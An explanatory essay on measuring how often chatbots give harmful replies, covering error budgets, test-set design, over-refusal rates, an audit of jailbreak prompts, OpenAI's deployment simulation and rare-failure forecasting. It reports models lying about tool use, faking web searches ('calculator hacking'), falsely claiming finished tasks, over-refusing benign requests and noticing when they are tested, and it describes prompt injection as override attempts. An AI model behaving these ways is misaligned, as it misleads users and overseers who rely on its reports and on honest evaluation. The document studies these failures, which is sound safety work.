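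Sharma and colleagues also used a cheaper model to screen out clearly irrelevant conversations, but they divided by all the conversations sampled. Dividing only by those that passed the screen would have given a higher rate that depended on how strict the screen was. The screen retained almost 90% of the relevant conversations. If it missed 10% of the severe distortions of belief, the true rate would be about 0.084% instead of 0.076%.

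### From a target to an allowance

A target for the percentage of safe conversations sets an error budget, which is the number of harmful conversations allowed. With a target of 99.9%, the example log's budget is 1,000 a week, about three times the actual 337. The grader's 1,303 flags would exceed that budget, so the company should compare its target with the corrected rate.

A single allowance should not pool minor and grave harms. Suppose an update removes 150 conversations that score 4 on the severity scale but adds 50 that score 7. The total falls from 337 to 237, which looks like an improvement, but the number of the gravest cases rises from 12 to 62.

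Google's reliability handbook suggests separate targets for different classes of request, such as 99.99% availability for paying customers and 99.9% for others. It also recommends setting more than one target for the same measure. For example, a service might have to answer 90% of requests within 100 milliseconds and 99% within 400. A company could likewise require 99.95% of its chatbot's conversations to score below 4 and 99.995% to score below 6. With 337 harmful conversations, the example log meets the first target. It misses the second because 57 conversations score 6 or higher and the target allows only 50.

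A percentage target can also permit a very large number of grave harms. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a 99.9% target would allow 100,000 harmful ones daily. The 0.076% rate of severe distortions of belief would meet that target, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that it would produce about 76,000 cases a day. For grave harms, a company can add a limit on the number of cases that stays fixed as more people use the product.

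Google's methods for choosing a reliability target need care when applied to harm. In one example, its engineers round a service's recent success rate of 97.123% down to a starting target of 97%, acknowledging that the service meets it by design. For a chatbot, this would treat the current amount of harm as acceptable without asking whether it is. Google also argues against a target of 100%, partly because users gain less and less from each improvement in reliability. This is less persuasive for harmful outputs, since a user can usually retry a failed request but can't undo an overdose. A company can't guarantee that its chatbot will never cause grave harm, but it can investigate every confirmed case and refuse to set an allowance for such harm.

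Google advises companies to agree in advance on what to do when an allowance runs out, such as halting new releases until the service recovers. For a safety target, the agreement should also fix the severity cut-off. Otherwise, a company that missed its target could more than halve the count of harmful conversations in the example log by raising the cut-off from 4 to 5.

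## Building a fixed set of test prompts

Before a model's release there is no production traffic to count, so someone has to write or hand-pick the prompts that make up the valid set. If every model answers the same fixed set of prompts the same number of times, a change in users can't affect the rate, as it can with live traffic. But the people who choose the prompts have a large influence on the result.

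### Violative and benign requests

A test needs both violative requests, which the system should not fulfil, and benign ones, which it should. The violative set gives the harmful-output rate and the benign set gives the over-refusal rate. Three imaginary systems show why one set isn't enough.

| System | Harmful-output rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% |
| Fulfils everything | 100% | 0% |
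| Refuses half of all requests at random | 50% | 50% |

Pooling the two sets into one score hides the difference. The system that refuses everything would handle 90% of the prompts correctly if 900 were violative and 100 were benign, but only 10% if the numbers were reversed.

The benign prompts should also cover the same subjects as the violative ones. If they were all about recipes and spreadsheets, a system that refused every message containing the word "poison" could do well on both sets and still refuse to help a parent whose child had swallowed detergent. Anthropic uses the same 16 policy areas and seven languages for both sets. In its September 2026 results, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmful replies to 5.33% of violative requests through the API and refused none of the benign ones. On claude.ai, it gave harmful replies to 0.47% of violative requests and refused 0.34% of benign ones.

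Two rates don't always produce a clear ranking. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 did better on both measures than Claude Sonnet 5, which had rates of 0.80% and 1.54%. Through the API, Sonnet 5 gave harmful replies less often than Fable 5.1 (3.33%) but refused benign requests more often (0.59%). The better model for API use depends on how much harm a developer would accept to avoid a refusal.

An over-refusal rate also applies only to the kinds of benign request in the test set. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model refused 0.06% of the benign requests, compared with 0.71% for Claude Opus 4.6. But on a separate set of political prompts, which tests whether a model treats opposing views evenly, it refused 13.5%, compared with 4.0% for Opus 4.6.

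### An audit of 160 "harmful" prompts

A violative set measures harm only if fulfilling its prompts would break the policy. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues wrote to compare 17 jailbreak methods. The set has ten prompts for each of 16 categories, which are based on the usage policies of companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI. Without a jailbreak, the tested models fulfilled 31% to 52% of the prompts overall and 80% to 94% in some categories, including adult content. Rates this high mean that either the models were very unsafe or many of the prompts were harmless.

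For the political category, Chouldechova and colleagues compared each prompt with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. That policy prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups.

| Would fulfilling the prompt break the policy? | Prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 1 | How to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages |
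| Borderline | 7 | Whether the model can provide persuasive scripts for calling constituents |
| No | 2 | Whether the model can generate policy proposals for a candidate |

Most of the prompts are questions about whether the model can do something, and they omit details such as who the candidate is. Meta's Llama 3 refused the one clear violation. In response to a question about whether it could generate campaign materials for various demographic groups, it offered to help and requested more information. It also interpreted the question as being about marketing, because the prompt never mentioned politics.

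A model that refused the clear violation and answered the other nine prompts could have an attack success rate of 90% in this category without clearly breaking the policy once. Chu and colleagues reported a rate of more than 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the highest of any category, and stressed that the attacks succeeded despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition. The audit undermines that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the models would refuse real violations, because only one prompt clearly tests for them.

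Rates are also hard to compare across categories. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that test authors rarely make the prompts equally hard across subjects, so a model may face much easier prompts on adult content than on hate. With only ten prompts per category, each prompt also moves the category's rate by ten percentage points.

An author can avoid many of these problems by recording which part of the policy each prompt would violate and what a violating answer would contain. A second person can then check the prompts and move the borderline ones to a separate set. The record should include the policy's date, since OpenAI revised its policy several times after Chu and colleagues first published their work.

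### Harmful prompts with safe answers

Whether an interaction is harmful depends on the model's answer as well as the prompt, so even a correct prompt label isn't enough to determine it. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to get into a neighbor's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines and offers help in case the user is locked out of their own network. Another lists the steps, and only that interaction is harmful, even though both models received the same harmful prompt.

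To measure how often this happens, Mishra and colleagues gave 6,000 prompts from four public sources to each of seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Another model graded whether each response complied with a malicious intent. They dropped 56 responses without a clear grade, which left 41,944 prompt-response pairs.

The sources had labeled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 1,535 responses, or 3.7%, were harmful. At least one model failed on 509 of the prompts (8.5%). Of those, 159 caused exactly one model to fail, and only 18 caused all seven to fail. The share of harmful responses ranged from 1.5% for the larger Qwen model to 6.2% for the largest Gemma model.

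The gap between 53% and 3.7% is partly due to how "malicious" was defined. Only 520 of the 3,178 malicious prompts were plainly harmful instructions. The other 84% were prompt injections, which here means attempts to override a model's instructions. An injection can succeed without harming anyone, such as when a user tells a model to forget its instructions and write a poem, and it does.

The 3.7% rate includes responses to benign prompts. The published agreement between prompt labels and response labels implies that about 1,500 of the harmful responses were to malicious prompts, so the harmful-output rate on malicious prompts alone was just under 7%. On the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, the rate was 43%. A developer could report any of these three rates from the same set of responses.

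The grader's mistakes add some uncertainty. Two people labeled 1,050 of the pairs, and their reported agreement with the grader implies that one confirmed about 85% of its harmful labels and the other about 58%. If those proportions held for all the pairs, the confirmed harmful responses would make up 3.1% or 2.1% of the total, both far below 53%. These figures don't include any harmful responses that the grader missed.

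A prompt's label should determine only which set the prompt belongs to, and a grader should judge each response. If a developer counted every malicious prompt as a harmful interaction, all seven models would have a harmful-interaction rate of 53%, regardless of how they behaved.

A benign prompt can also lead to harm, as when a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in response to an ordinary question about a painkiller. Mishra and colleagues' grader checked for compliance with a malicious intent, so it could easily have missed such a mistake. Developers who want to measure accidental harm have to check the answers to benign prompts for harmful content as well as for refusals.

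### Selecting for difficulty

A test is saturated when nearly every model passes it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applies the term to the company's standard set of requests for disallowed content. Recent models had scored almost perfectly, so the set no longer showed whether a new model was safer. OpenAI planned to stop publishing those results and instead report results on a harder set, the Production Benchmarks, in which most conversations have several rounds. OpenAI calls the prompts in this harder set "challenging prompts" in its later reports.

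One advantage of hard prompts is that a tester can need fewer of them to detect a difference between models. Suppose two models have harmful-output rates of 0.2% and 0.1% on an easy set. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 23,500 prompts per model. If a harder set raised the rates to 20% and 10%, about 200 per model would be enough.

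A new test can saturate quickly. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models had saturated them. It had introduced newer tests with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On one of these, GPT-6 Astra already resists 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions. On another, which hides malicious instructions in outside content, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

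A test set labeled harder doesn't always produce lower scores. Anthropic introduced higher-difficulty tests with Claude Opus 4.6 and later ran them on Mythos Preview. The table gives the share of harmless replies to violative requests in English.

| Model | Standard set | Higher-difficulty set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.64% | 99.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.00% | 99.27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.37% | 99.19% |

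All three models did better on the supposedly harder set, at least partly because only the standard set included requests about illegal drugs, which Mythos Preview often handled badly.

### How old failures favor a new model

OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks from conversations that its existing models had handled badly and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic.

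As with OpenAI's automated mental health test, this kind of selection favors a new model. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 1,000 of 10,000 candidate prompts, including 400 that both fail on.

| Prompts in the test | Number | Old model's harmful-output rate | New model's harmful-output rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 10,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Old model's failures | 1,000 | 100% | 40% |
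| New model's failures | 1,000 | 40% | 100% |
| Failures of either model | 1,600 | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The models are equally safe on the full list, but a test built from the old model's failures makes the new one look much safer. If the test includes every prompt that either model failed, their failure rates are equal again, but both are far above 10%.

Chance contributes to the old model's failures too, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose the old model always fails 500 prompts and fails another 1,000 half the time. A first run would produce about 1,000 failures, 500 from each group. If the developer reran the old model on those 1,000 prompts, it would fail only about 750, so its failure rate would drop from 100% to 75% with no change in the model. A developer should therefore rerun the old model on the finished set to get a baseline. This removes the bias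 that comes from chance, but the set still overrepresents prompts that the old model consistently fails, which biases the comparison against it.

Selecting prompts that defeated a third model can help if that model is not more closely related to one of the two being compared than to the other. In the data from Mishra and colleagues, 43 prompts defeated all three Gemma models but none of the Llama or Qwen models. A test made of those prompts would give every Gemma model a harmful-output rate of 100% and every other model a rate of 0%. Because related models tend to share weaknesses, a company that builds a test from its own models' failures may make its competitors look safer than they are.

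OpenAI's list of known jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra has a similar bias. The attacker models that generated the prompts were instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI says that lower scores for GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data for GPT-6 Astra. This helps show whether the model learned to resist more than particular attacks, but it doesn't remove the new model's advantage if the attacker developed its prompts against older models.

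A test also stops measuring the same thing once developers include it in a model's training data, as Chouldechova and colleagues note. Keeping some of the prompts private reduces this risk.

### When the categories change

Even a carefully built set eventually needs revision, and a revision can break a series of results. Between testing Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic changed its categories in three ways:

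- It added a category for illegal and controlled substances.
- It split the category for suicide and self-harm, which had included disordered eating, in two.
- It merged its tests on child grooming and sexualization into one on child sexual abuse and exploitation.

On the revised set, Mythos Preview gave harmless replies to 97.84% of violative requests, compared with 99.27% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes almost all of the gap to the new category, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 failed less than 5% of the time. On the higher-difficulty set, which has no prompts about illegal substances, the two models scored nearly the same.

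Anthropic ran both models on the revised set, so the comparison is fair, and Mythos Preview handled requests about drugs worse than Opus 4.6. A reader who saw only the totals could wrongly conclude that Mythos Preview was less safe on every subject. Comparing its 97.84% with the total Anthropic originally published for Opus 4.6 would be a worse mistake, because the two scores would come from different prompts.

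The overall gap also depends on how much weight each part of the test receives. The models differed by at least 20 percentage points on illegal substances but by only 1.43 points overall, so that new category can account for no more than about 7% of the total weight. If it had accounted for 20%, the overall gap would have been at least 4 points.

The weight given to each language also affects the gap. Each model's overall score is the unweighted average of its scores in the seven languages. In English alone, the gap is 0.73 points, about half the overall gap. A developer whose users mostly write in English could reasonably give English more weight and would then report a smaller gap.

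Illegal substances were again the main weakness in Anthropic's September results. Through the API, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 94.67% of violative requests, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic attributed most of that gap to requests about illegal substances. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then add related practical details. In one case, it declined to give an injection dose but described how to make injecting safer.

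Anthropic grades such replies strictly to see more kinds of potential failure, and it counted many of them as harmful even though they discouraged drug use. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi sees some decline in the safety results of the next version, Fable 5.2, but suspects that the model is often right and the grading rules are wrong. Anthropic could test this by having specialists in addiction medicine review a random sample of the failures and publishing the share they considered harmful.

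Because Anthropic routinely updates its tests, a reader can't directly compare Fable 5.1's 94.67% with the 99.27% that Opus 4.6 scored in April.

Sometimes the prompts and the grading change together. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced its multi-turn test on influence operations, such as networks of fake accounts. The new test has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each, and even partial help toward a harmful outcome counts as a failure. A lower score than on the previous test could reflect harder scenarios, stricter grading or a less safe model. The 160 conversations also provide less evidence than 160 unrelated ones would, because a model that mishandles a scenario once is likely to mishandle it again.

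### Linking the old and new sets

Suppose a developer has a test set with prompts about violence and fraud, and a revised set adds 100 prompts about drugs. The developer can run both the old and new models on both sets to separate a change in the model from a change in the test.

| Category | Prompts | Old model: harmful | New model: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 10 (1%) |
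| Fraud | 900 | 18 (2%) | 9 (1%) |
| Drugs (new) | 100 | 4 (4%) | 20 (20%) |

Evaluators commonly weight the overall rate of harmful answers by prompt or by category. Weighting by prompt divides the number of harmful answers by the number of prompts, so larger categories count for more. Weighting by category averages the category rates, so each category counts equally.

| Model | Old set | Revised set, weighted by prompt | Revised set, weighted by category |
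|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| New model | 1.0% | 1.95% | 7.3% |

On the revised set, the new model's overall rate of harmful answers is slightly lower than the old model's if every prompt counts equally, but nearly three times as high if every category counts equally. Neither overall rate shows that the new model gives harmful answers half as often on violence and fraud but five times as often on drugs. The developer should therefore also publish the rate for each category.

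Suppose the developer weights by category and publishes only the old model's result on the old set and the new model's result on the revised set. The harmful-output rate appears to rise from 2.0% to 7.3%. The old model's rate on the revised set is 2.7%, so 0.7 points of the increase come from the new prompts and 4.7 from the new model, allowing for rounding. Changing the model first gives a different split, in which the new model lowers the rate by 1 point and changing the prompts then raises it by 6.3. Both calculations are correct, because the effect of the new model depends on which prompts it answers. Publishing all four results avoids choosing between them.

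Merging or splitting categories can change the overall rate of harmful answers even if the prompts and answers stay the same. Suppose a test has ten categories, and a model gives harmful answers to 10% of the prompts in one category and none in the others. The average across categories is 1%. If the developer splits that category into two, each with a rate of 10%, the average across the eleven categories rises to 1.8%. An overall rate that weights every prompt equally would not change.

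If an old model is no longer available, a developer can't run it on a revised set but can still run the new model on the old set. If only the grading rules have changed, the developer can also regrade the old model's saved answers. The old model may also have changed since its release. In its GPT-6 Astra results, OpenAI compared the new model with the latest versions of earlier models, which may score differently from the versions it first released. A report that links two sets should therefore identify the exact version of each model and the version of the test.

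## Estimating the rate in real use when harm is rare

A fixed set of prompts can be used to compare models, but it can't show how often harm occurs in real use. To estimate that rate, the valid set has to come from production traffic. Grading every conversation usually costs too much, so a company grades a random sample and uses the result to estimate the rate for the whole set.

### What a random sample can show

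A random sample of 10,000 conversations from the example log would contain 3.37 harmful ones on average. By chance, about 15% of such samples would contain no more than one, and about 6% would contain seven or more. A sample could therefore give an estimate of 10 or 70 per 100,000 when the true rate is 33.7.

A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of samples. If a sample of 10,000 conversations contains three harmful ones, the estimate is 30 per 100,000 and the interval runs from about 6 to 88 per 100,000.

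The estimate's precision depends mainly on how many harmful conversations the sample contains, not on its total size. An estimate within 20% of the true rate requires about 96 harmful conversations, and at this rate the company would have to read about 285,000 conversations to find that many. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version had halved the rate, it would have to grade about 140,000 conversations with each version.

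The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It doesn't account for the grader's mistakes or for users who keep their conversations out of the sample. It also assumes that the sampled events are independent, but messages from the same conversation are not.

### When the sample contains no harm

About 3.4% of samples of 10,000 conversations would contain no harmful ones. The measured rate in those samples would be 0%, but the company could not conclude that harm never occurs. It could only set an upper limit on the true rate.

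As before, *n* conversations with a true rate of *p* are all safe with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

upper limit ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no harm in 10,000 conversations, the limit is 30 per 100,000. With no harm in 300,000, it is 1 per 100,000. A company that drew one of the harm-free samples from the example log would conclude that the rate was below 30 per 100,000, and it would be slightly wrong. A 95% limit allows this kind of error in up to one sample in 20. The rule also assumes that the grader misses nothing. If it catches only half of the harm, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

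The same calculation shows how large a sample must be to find a problem. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behavior that occurs in 0.003% of conversations.

A new kind of failure may go unnoticed if it appears only once. Williams and colleagues looked for unknown misbehavior in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and found nothing new. They assumed that their audit would reliably find a behavior only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviors, any of which the audit might miss. Under these assumptions, they could rule out only behaviors that occurred at least 2.86 times per 100,000 conversations, or about 20 times in the sample. For a single behavior that an audit could not miss, the rule of three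 would have given a limit of 0.43 per 100,000.

### Sampling risky conversations more heavily

In a random sample of 10,000 conversations from the example log, about 280 would concern sensitive subjects, about 20 would be deliberate attempts, and the rest would be ordinary. If a classifier has already sorted the log, the company can use stratified sampling, which means reading more of the risky conversations and then weighting the results by each group's true share of the log.

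Suppose the company reads 8,000 ordinary conversations, 1,600 on sensitive subjects and 400 deliberate attempts. Each conversation it reads has a weight, which is the number of conversations it represents in the full log. The log contains 970,000 ordinary conversations, so each of the 8,000 has a weight of 970,000 / 8,000 = 121.25.

| Kind of conversation | In the log | Sampled | Weight | Harmful in sample | Estimated harmful in log |
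|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 970,000 | 8,000 | 121.25 | 1 | 121 |
| Sensitive subject | 28,000 | 1,600 | 17.5 | 8 | 140 |
| Deliberate attempt | 2,000 | 400 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | | 29 | 361 |

The weighted estimate is 36.1 per 100,000, close to the true 33.7. An analyst who forgot the weights and divided 29 by 10,000 would get 290 per 100,000, almost nine times the true rate.

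The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth, drops from about 18 per 100,000 with a simple random sample to about 12. A simple random sample would need about 23,000 conversations to match that. The improvement is much larger for rates within the risky groups. The standard error of the 5% rate among deliberate attempts is about 1.1 percentage points with 400 attempts, compared with 4.9 with the 20 that a simple random sample would contain.

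Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from ordinary conversations, where harm is rarest and each case has the largest weight. The estimate would have been 24 per 100,000 if the sample had contained no harmful ordinary conversations, and 48 if it had contained two. Shifting more of the sample to risky conversations would find more harm but make the overall rate less precise. A sample of 1,000 ordinary conversations, 7,000 sensitive ones and all 2,000 deliberate attempts would contain about 135 harmful conversations, but the standard error for the whole log would be about 31, well above that of a simple random sample.

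The groups don't have to be subjects. Some of the methods compared in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a study of language models that work with code, group test cases by a predicted risk score, sample at random within each group and combine the results in the same way. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) dispenses with fixed groups and repeatedly adjusts the sampling towards the kinds of case that have failed so far. Its estimate is

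rate = average of (1 if the case failed, 0 if not) × *P* / *Q*

where *P* is the probability of the case in the target population and *Q* its probability in the adjusted sample. A case that is ten times as common in the sample as in the population therefore counts for a tenth. Very large weights are dangerous because one case can dominate the result, so the method draws part of the sample from the original population. If that part is a tenth of the sample, no weight can exceed ten.

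### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Sampling real use normally has to wait until after release. In June 2026, OpenAI published a way to estimate the rate beforehand, which it calls deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
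3. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, then fix the list of categories and the instructions for the graders.
4. Grade the replies. The share that falls into each category is the forecast for real use.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

Between August 2025 and March 2026, the study drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, after the exclusions described earlier. It tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence, and nine covered other misbehavior, such as inventing the results of a web search.

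The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. On disallowed content, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right for 12 (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for OpenAI's challenging prompts. Three of the six mistakes with the challenging prompts were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test predicted no change. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

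It also gives a rate that users might encounter, which a hard test doesn't. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

Models also rarely recognize the simulation as a test, which matters because a model may behave better when it detects a test. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, about the same share as for real ones, compared with at least 98.9% for conventional tests.

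### The preregistered test

For GPT-5.4, the researchers published their forecasts and how they would judge them before looking at the results. They revised the forecasts in April 2026 because they had improved the simulation. This was after the model's release but before they had seen the data from real use. Their main hypothesis was that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2.

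The results did not support it. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score was based on the probability each forecast assigned to the number of cases that later occurred, with lower probabilities scoring worse, so a large error on a common behavior worsened the score most.

| Behavior (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
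|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common. It predicted far too low a rate of fabricated facts, and the old rate would have been a much better forecast. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from the old rate would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

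When a new model behaves much like the old one, the old rate is a forecast that is hard to improve on. The simulation's forecast was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. A developer can't simply use the simulation for the first group and the old rate for the second, because it doesn't know in advance which categories will change.

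The researchers also tested a secondary hypothesis by comparing the simulation with rates estimated from the challenging prompts. The simulation did better in six of nine categories and on average (p = 0.047). But they had found and corrected an error in the challenging-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmation.

### The simulated environment and the traffic

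A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because users change what they ask. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also running GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations. These openings reflected what its users actually asked, so any remaining difference from GPT-5.4's real rate had to come mainly from the simulated environment. Comparing this run with GPT-5.4's run on GPT-5.2 conversations showed the effect of changes in what users asked.

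In a made-up example, a behavior occurs 40 times per 100,000 replies in real use. The simulation gives a rate of 20 with the new model's conversations and 10 with the old model's. The simulated environment halves the estimate and the old traffic halves it again, so the forecast is a quarter of the real rate. If the old conversations had instead given 30, the two errors would have partly canceled, and the forecast would have been closer to the real rate even though the simulated environment still halved the estimate.

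For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. Without that source of error, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, which they have since fixed.

Later results suggest that the environment has improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of 1.2-fold when OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own traffic. Most of the larger errors were in rare categories, where chance could explain them. The card also forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol would break the harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies. But OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could no longer fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. Improving the method had made results from before and after the change hard to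 compare, as revising a test set can.

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, websites and other systems that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past responses. When a model had to pick the real run from a pair, it wrongly chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked these resources.

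The simulation of GPT-6 Astra's coding tasks was somewhat less convincing, at 42.6%. OpenAI found that the model's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so some of this gap may be due to differences between GPT-6 Astra and those models. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which GPT-6 Astra or its predecessor showed such awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor.

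Better software can't remove the error caused by changes in traffic. If deliberate attempts grew to 1% of conversations after the example week, as they did earlier, even a perfect simulation based on that week would forecast less than half the real rate. Every such forecast depends on the traffic the company sampled. New tools, news events, school holidays and changes to privacy settings can all change later traffic, and a more capable model may attract uses that nobody tried with the old one.

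Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period to cover seasonal changes, but later concluded that the most recent ones might have worked better. Their evidence for this is imperfect because OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those months. A company can reduce the error caused by a change in the mix of requests after release by forecasting a separate rate for each type of request and then reweighting the rates.

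### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, whose creators gave people free access to ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish the conversations. When OpenAI's researchers used WildChat to estimate real rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic.

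This is surprisingly good for conversations that were two to three years old. WildChat would even have revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at about the rate seen in real use, although none of the original conversations came from a model known for that behavior. But some estimates were much less accurate than the average. Sheahan and Carroll, who included two more models, found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If an outsider estimated 10 per 100,000, the real rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

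The estimates were much worse for six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. The sample has little of the long, tool-based work in which such failures arise.

Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When the grader worked without it, the average error for misleading and similar behavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. A larger obstacle may be that OpenAI ran its test with the safeguards that protect real users, so an outsider who uses an API may be testing a different system.

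WildChat's main benefit is that anyone can put the same realistic requests to models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of those models also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

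That agreement doesn't show that ordinary chats can measure high-stakes risks. Sheahan and Carroll suggest both rankings may mostly reflect common failings, such as inventing facts. GPT-5.4, the judge, may also favor OpenAI's models. Using OpenAI's older o3 as the judge barely changed the order, but o3 could have the same bias. Only OpenAI has compared WildChat with private traffic, so nobody knows whether WildChat predicts real rates equally well for other companies' models.

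### Failures too rare for the sample

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. A prompt that produced one safe answer might produce a harmful one if the model answered it thousands of times. Some researchers therefore try to get more information from each prompt by estimating the probability that it produces a harmful answer, instead of recording a single pass or fail.

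Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to project from a small test to a much larger deployment. They model how the probability for the riskiest prompt grows with the number of prompts. If we write this probability as 10^(−*k*), they predict that *k* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one in a million chance of producing harm (*k* = 6), and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance (*k* = 4). Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies *k* by two thirds. For the riskiest of 10,000 prompts, *k* is about 2.67 and the chance of harm is 0.2%. For the riskiest of 100,000, *k* is about 1.78 and the chance is 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

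The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, that share was 72% and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

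To check the forecasts with less computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than the probability of any harmful answer. The method also assumes that future prompts will resemble those in the test, although attackers adapt. The largest deployments in the study were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test, while popular chatbots handle billions of messages a day.

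Estimating a tiny probability of harm can take many sampled answers, even for one prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number by altering the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. The researchers sample answers from that version and weight each one by how likely the original model is to give it, relative to the unsafe version. For example, if the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer 10% of the time and the original is 10,000 times less likely to give it, the original's estimated probability of giving that answer is 1 in 100,000. Sampling directly from the original would take about 300,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it once or more.

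This works only if the unsafe model fails in the same ways as the original. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested weighted estimates on insecure computer code, where a model can fail in many ways. When the unsafe model produced few of the original's typical failures, the estimates were far below the directly counted rate. Sometimes they were far too high, because one rare failure appeared by chance and received an enormous weight.

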